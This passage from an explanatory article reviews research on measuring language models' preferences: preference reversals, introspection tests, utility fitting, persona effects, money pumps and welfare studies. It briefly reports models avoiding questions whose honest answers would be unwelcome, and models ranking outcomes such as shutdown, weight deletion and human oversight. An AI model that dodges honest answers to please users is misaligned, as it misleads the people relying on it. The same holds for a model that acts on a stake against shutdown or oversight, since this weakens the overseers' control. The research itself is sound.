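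Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the experiment with Qwen3 32B and found that it learned preferences long before it could describe them accurately. After 1,000 training steps, its choices matched the intended weights well (a correlation of 0.82), but its reports matched its choices only weakly (0.25). After 3,000 steps, the correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report its preferences.

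They then tested whether the choices and the reports had a shared internal cause. Across 32 pairs of models, they measured which of the newly trained components mattered for choosing and which mattered for reporting. The similarity between the two patterns averaged 0.34 in models with accurate reports and 0.08 in the others. The two groups overlapped too much for the similarity score to establish whether an individual model's reports are accurate. All the accurate models were built on the later checkpoint and all the inaccurate ones on the earlier, so the later checkpoint's extra training may explain some of the difference.

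The same method could test for preference reversals. A tester could train a model to choose gambles by fixed weights on probability and prize, then ask for selling prices in separate calls. If the choices followed the trained weights but the prices implied more weight on the prize, that would be direct evidence that the pricing question had changed the weighting.

### What each test can establish

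| Test | What it can establish | Access needed | Typical false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing the reasoning | Whether the choice depends on the written text | Editable reasoning, or the model's weights for unlearning | The model reacts to the foreign text itself |
| Hints | Whether reasons omit a known influence | Public interface | The model would have given the hinted answer anyway |
| Reversed questions | Whether a model justifies contradictory answers | Public interface | The question is ambiguous or the options are tied |
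| Cited and actual factors | Which influences the explanations omit or overstate | Public interface | One edit changes two factors |
| Probes | Whether the answer is predictable before the reasoning | Activations | The probe reads the question, not a decision |
| Trained-in preferences | Whether a model can report weights that the tester knows | Ability to train the model | Too few choices to infer the weights accurately |

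### An order of tests for a public interface

A tester with only a public interface should start with the cheapest tests, whose results also help to interpret the later ones.

1. Ask the original question 100 times in each order, and save the choices and the reasons. If the order changes the choice and the reasons don't mention it, the tester has already found an omitted influence.
2. Ask about gambles of clearly unequal value in both directions. Scoring this takes no judgment about what counts as mentioning a factor.
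3. Change one factor at a time, beginning with details that should not matter, such as the names of the bets. Compare each shift with how often the reasons cite that factor.
4. Add a hint. Report how often the model follows it, how often it mentions it, and how often it gave the same answer without it.
5. If the interface can continue from text that the tester supplies, ask for visible working and change a number in it. This tests the visible working, not the hidden reasoning.

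With 100 calls per version, a fall from 80% to 60% has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, so detecting smaller shifts takes more calls. The tester should also list every factor and hint tried, because a model that passes may still respond to one that nobody tested.

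## What procedure-dependence allows one to say about a model's preferences

Suppose a model picks the P-bet in 80% of its choices but usually sets a higher price on the $-bet. A tester can report both results without deciding which gamble the model prefers. To go further, the tester has to explain why the results differ. The model may form a preference only when someone asks for one, or it may have a single preference that errors obscure. It may also imitate people without preferring anything itself, or the two questions may call for different answers.

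### Preferences formed while answering

Paul Slovic, one of the discoverers of preference reversals, argued in 1995 that people often construct a preference when asked for it, instead of recalling one they already have. The question influences which features they weigh, so it helps create the preference it was meant to measure. If he is right, there is often no existing ranking to compare a choice or a price against.

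The idea suits language models, because a model in a fresh call has no record of what it preferred in the last one. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (Hung, 2026) tested it by asking eight models about the same 15 outcomes in five ways. The outcomes all concerned the models themselves, and included shutdown, repetitive work and human oversight. The five procedures were a forced choice between two outcomes, a prediction of that choice, an exchange rate between outcomes, and two tests of how intense an outcome had to be before a model gave up points over it, one describing intensity in numbers and the other in words.

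Hung then measured how much the models differed in their rankings of the outcomes. Differences that changed with the procedure made up 87.6% of the variance (0.1963, compared with 0.0279 for differences that held across procedures). In simulations where each model had one fixed ranking, noise alone made this share 27.8% on average. Forced choices agreed almost perfectly with predictions of those choices (a correlation of 0.99) but were unrelated to the results of the numerical intensity test (0.01).

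The 87.6% figure describes only the differences between models, which made up about a fifth of all the variation, and leaves out any ranking that the models shared. It therefore does not mean that the procedure determines seven-eighths of a model's answer. The figure also covers just five of the eight models, because the other three, including Claude, gave too many unusable answers.

A constructed preference can still be stable. Someone who multiplies 37 by 24 constructs the answer, but should get 888 every time. In Hung's data, the models differed over human oversight in largely the same way under every procedure, with a reliability of 0.894 on a scale from 0 to 1. The models in the May experiment also seldom gave contradictory answers when one gamble was plainly better. Calling preferences constructed therefore explains little unless it also predicts which ones will change with the question.

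### One utility behind noisy answers

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) make the best-known case for a single underlying preference. They gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a set of 500, such as receiving a kayak or a fall in global poverty, and asked which state of the world the model would prefer. The model had to reply "A" or "B".

From the answers they estimated an average utility μ for each outcome and a standard deviation σ, which allows the utility to vary from one answer to the next. The probability of choosing x over y is then

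P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability under the bell curve. If the P-bet has an average utility of 1.0 and the $-bet 0.5, each with a standard deviation of 0.5, the formula gives Φ(0.71), so the model picks the P-bet 76% of the time. The other 24% of its choices are noise around one preference.

This formula fit larger models better than smaller ones. The largest models gave circular preferences in fewer than 1% of sampled triples, compared with 25% expected from coin tosses. Rankings from GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini also stayed similar when Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions, relabeled the options or placed the questions inside software logs.

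Critics of forced choice object that a person might reject the whole question and pick "A" only because the instructions demand a letter. That answer would be weak evidence of what the person would do in a real decision. Mazeika and colleagues reply that such answers show up as indifference. GPT-4o, for example, picked "A" whether $3,000 or a car was listed first, but it chose the money in both orders when the sum was $10,000 and the car in both orders when the sum was $1,000. Averaging the two orders turns the $3,000 answers into an even split, and it made the fitted utilities better at predicting new choices.

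That is a good defense of forced choice for near-ties, but it does not show that the firm choices would carry over to other situations, or that an even split always means two options are equally good. When *Mind the Gap* let models answer "equal preference" or "depends", they gave one of those answers in 48% to 100% of general comparisons between values.

The checks with translations and new labels also used forced choices, so they establish stability only within one procedure. Mazeika and colleagues did run one test with open-ended questions, such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. The two procedures therefore often agreed, but many answers did not match. Utilities that fit similarly well also failed to work as incentives when Zhou and Ackerman offered the outcomes as prizes.

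*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* accounts for errors more fully. It estimates how much weight a model gives to its own payoff, a partner's payoff, equality and the environment. At the same time, it estimates tendencies that could distort the model's choices, such as looking only one round ahead, repeating the last action or sometimes choosing at random.

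The researchers applied this method to three models in three games about shared resources and in 15 tests of preferences, ten established and five new. In the tests, the models weighed their own payoff and their partner's about equally. In the games, they gave the partner's payoff almost no weight. Poor planning cannot fully explain this gap, because the gap persisted in the final round, when there was nothing left to plan for. But preferences and errors estimated in one game predicted choices in the others fairly well. A single utility function with errors may therefore describe a model across similar tasks, even if the same function does not also describe its answers to a questionnaire.

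The weakness of this approach is that preferences can be hard to tell apart from errors. A model that picks the P-bet 70% of the time might have a mild preference for it. Or it might have a very strong preference but answer at random in 60% of calls, since 40% + half of 60% is also 70%. The games were similarly ambiguous. Models told to value only the environment had an average estimated environmental weight of 0.99 in one game but 0.42 in another. They may have followed the instruction less closely in the second game. But restraint in that game could also raise a player's own earnings, so the same choices could reflect concern for either the environment or earnings.

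The researchers acknowledge that their method doesn't uniquely separate preferences from errors. A single utility function can therefore fit any mismatch between choices and prices if the tester lets pricing errors take whatever size and direction fit the data. The claim that one utility function explains both is testable only if errors estimated from some gambles must also predict the prices of others.

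### Imitation

A model trained on human writing might give the answers that some person or character would give, without preferring anything itself. Yechiam and Tarabeih found, using invented currencies, that models copy human tastes described in a prompt. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) found a direction in models' activations that predicts which tasks a model will choose, but what the direction represents changes with the persona the model has adopted. The paper found no clear set of preferences underlying all the personas.

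A change of procedure may lead the model to play a different character, perhaps a cautious adviser when it chooses between gambles and a hard-nosed seller when it prices them. If so, there may be no one gamble that the model really prefers, just as an actor's characters need not all prefer the same one.

But the origin of a preference doesn't determine whether it exists. People also learn many of their tastes by copying others. The researchers could change what a model chose by adjusting the direction in its activations, so the direction affects the choices as well as correlating with them. Different personas also shared some of the same internal representation. A business that always uses a model with the same system prompt can reasonably ask what the model prefers under that prompt, whether or not imitation produced the preference. Because the preference may come from imitation, the business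 has a reason to test again whenever the prompt changes.

### Different questions, different answers

Sometimes a mismatch is reasonable. A business that is short of cash might sensibly call a customer with an 80% chance of a $500 job before one with a 20% chance of a $2,000 job. It might still ask more for the second lead when selling both to a larger company, because the price depends on the buyer's needs and a larger company can afford to wait for a big sale. The game results may have a similar explanation, since a model could treat dividing money as a question of fairness and a game as something to win.

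This reasoning can be used to excuse any inconsistency after the fact. It is also hard to apply to the standard experiment, where the lowest acceptable selling price should be the gamble's certainty equivalent. A tester can check it by giving both questions the same purpose. The choice prompt could state that the model will play the chosen gamble once and keep the winnings. The pricing prompt could state the same and add that nobody will negotiate. If the reversals continue, a difference in purpose probably doesn't explain them.

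### What consistent choices leave open

A model can be perfectly consistent within each procedure and still reverse its preferences between them. Here is an invented example with three gambles that each have an expected value of $4.

| Gamble | Rank in choices | Selling price | Rank by price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of $5 | 1 | $3.80 | 3 |
| 40% chance of $10 | 2 | $4.60 | 2 |
| 20% chance of $20 | 3 | $5.50 | 1 |

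The model's choices are transitive because it takes the first gamble over the second, the second over the third, and the first over the third. Its prices must also be transitive, since numbers have a fixed order, but they rank the gambles in exactly the opposite order. A transitivity test that used only choices would give this model a perfect score and would not detect the reversal.

Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025), in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, tested whether the choices of ten Llama 2 and Llama 3 models were transitive. They used five sets of five gambles, in both orders and six formats, for a total of 60,000 choices. They applied two criteria. The first required a model that picked A over B and B over C at least half the time to also pick A over C at least half the time. The second allowed a model to switch between several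 rankings if each was transitive.

Only 11 of 600 tests gave substantial evidence of a violation. All 11 involved models trained for chat or instruction following, and seven involved Llama 3 8B Instruct. Six of the 11 occurred in the format that showed percentages and dollar signs, so even the rate of violations depended partly on presentation.

A model can pass these tests without having a preference. Song and colleagues combined the two orders before the analysis, so a model that always picked the gamble listed first would appear to choose every gamble half the time, which satisfies both criteria. The models were also old and had to answer with a single token. The results are good evidence that circular choices were rare in this format, but they aren't evidence about prices. Consistent prices have limits too, since Ford and colleagues found that two pricing questions can identify the same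 offer as better but give different amounts.

A reversal does not show that the model has no preferences, either. The model in the table would presumably choose an 80% chance of $20 over a 20% chance of $5, and price it higher too. Its preferences are clear when one gamble is better in every respect, but depend on the procedure when the gambles involve a trade-off. A model with no preference would also be more likely to answer randomly or follow the order of the options than to repeat the same reversal over hundreds of calls.

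### Whether a trader could exploit a reversal

The cycle of trades in the first section is called a money pump because the model accepts each trade but ends up with the same gamble and $1.70 less. The table shows one cycle for a model that starts with $20 in cash.

| Trade | Model's gamble | Model's cash |
|---|---|---|
| Start | $-bet | $20.00 |
| Swaps the $-bet for the P-bet | P-bet | $20.00 |
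| Sells the P-bet for $3.80 | None | $23.80 |
| Buys the $-bet for $5.50 | $-bet | $18.30 |

After 11 cycles the model has lost $18.70 and can't afford a twelfth, although nobody has played either gamble.

This requires more than a preference reversal:

- The model must be willing to pay $5.50 for the $-bet, not just ask that much when selling it. If it would pay only $3.60, the trader would lose 20 cents a cycle. Tests that collect only selling prices can't establish this.
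- The model must accept the swap when it already owns the $-bet, which is a slightly different decision from choosing between two gambles it doesn't own.
- The model must keep giving the same answers as its losses grow. Most of the people whom Lichtenstein and Slovic confronted with such a cycle changed their answers. A model might do the same if it could see its trading record, but separate calls would hide that record.
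- Nothing else can stop the trades, such as fees, a spending limit or a person who reviews them.

A trader can also profit from a model that has no preference reversal, so a model's trading losses don't prove that it has one. Suppose a model's price for the $-bet averages $4 but varies between $3 and $5 from call to call. A trader who can keep asking for quotes will buy at $3 and sell at $5, gaining $2 each time. A business can prevent these losses by fixing one price for each gamble. To prevent the cycle in the table, it must also make the model's choices follow from those prices.

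Most users are more likely to be harmed by a bad price than by an endless cycle. A trader who sells the model a single $-bet for $5.50 makes $1.50 on average. A consistently risk-seeking buyer might also accept that deal for a chance at $20. The money pump is worse because the model pays $1.70 and gets nothing.

### Tests of preferences for welfare

Whether different procedures agree also matters to researchers who want to know whether things can go well or badly for an AI system itself. Many theories of welfare hold that satisfying someone's preferences tends to make them better off, so a reliable measure of a model's preferences might indicate its welfare, if it has any. According to Hung, Anthropic has committed to asking its models about their retirement before it happens and publishing their answers.

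Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, compared what three Claude models said with what they did. They repeatedly asked each model what it would like to talk about, then placed it in a virtual building with four rooms. Each room held letters on one subject: the model's favorite topics, coding problems, repetitive tasks or criticism. After a tour of all four, the model was free to move around and read. In some sessions, entering the favorite-topics room cost 20 coins and entering the criticism room cost two. In others, the favorite-topics room paid two coins and the criticism room paid 20.

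Stated preferences and behavior generally correlated, though more strongly for some models and conditions than for others. This correlation is better evidence of a preference than either measure alone, because the two could easily have disagreed. But both might also reflect a habit of returning to certain topics, which may have nothing to do with welfare. In a second experiment, the models answered a 42-item questionnaire on topics like autonomy and purpose in life. Irrelevant changes to the prompt, such as asking for a flower emoji after every word, generally altered their scores. Tagliabue and Dung remain uncertain whether they measured welfare at all.

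*AI Revealed Preferences* used a stricter behavioral test by requiring 20 models to perform the tasks they chose. The models tended to choose shorter tasks when the work was tedious, such as alphabetizing items, than when it was creative. They also avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome. A model might avoid such questions because training rewarded it for pleasing users, so choices need interpretation too.

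In Hung's comparison, the reliability was zero for four of the outcomes that matter for welfare, including the deletion of a model's weights and the freedom to leave a distressing conversation. Hung concludes that the experiment could not measure these preferences. That is true of differences between models, but a reliability of zero doesn't show that the models were indifferent. If all five had wanted equally strongly to leave distressing conversations, the reliability would also have been zero, because there would have been no difference to detect.

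Refusals also make the answers hard to interpret. Claude declined 18.4% of Hung's questions and answered zero to every scored exchange-rate question. A low score on such a test might reflect a reluctance to put a price on these outcomes rather than a lack of interest in them. And if preferences belong to personas, as *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* suggests, it isn't clear whose welfare the answers would describe.

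### Rules for testing and reporting

1. Ask in the form in which the model will act. If it will rank sales leads, test its rankings, and if it will bid on them, test its bids. In the game experiments, preferences estimated from one game generally matched those from another game better than the 15 separate tests did.
2. Use at least two procedures of different kinds. A choice and a prediction of the same choice hardly count as two. By Hung's estimate, doubling the repetitions from five to ten would raise the reliability of a model's ranking only from 0.35 to 0.38, while doubling the number of procedures from five to ten would raise it to 0.52.
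3. Let the model say that two options are equal or that it can't decide, at least in some of the calls. Report how often it does so, and how often it refuses.
4. If the model is estimating what a particular person would want, ask that person the same questions. Ford and colleagues point out that people are inconsistent too, so what matters is whether the model is less consistent than the person it stands in for.
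5. Report the range of results in a common unit.
6. Name the procedure in the claim, along with the system prompt and the reasoning setting.

The range shows which decisions depend on the procedure. Suppose a model's choices between the $-bet and sure amounts imply that the bet is worth $3.10 to it, but its median selling price is $5.50. By either figure, the model would prefer the bet to a sure $2 and a sure $7 to the bet. Offered a sure $4, it would take the money by the first figure and the bet by the second, so a user should decide which form of question fits the task before relying on either figure.

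In 200 separate calls at the default reasoning setting, with no system prompt, the model chose the P-bet over the $-bet 80% of the time. It valued the $-bet at $3.10 in choices against sure amounts and at $5.50 when asked for a selling price. These two sentences would summarize the results better than "The model is risk-averse."
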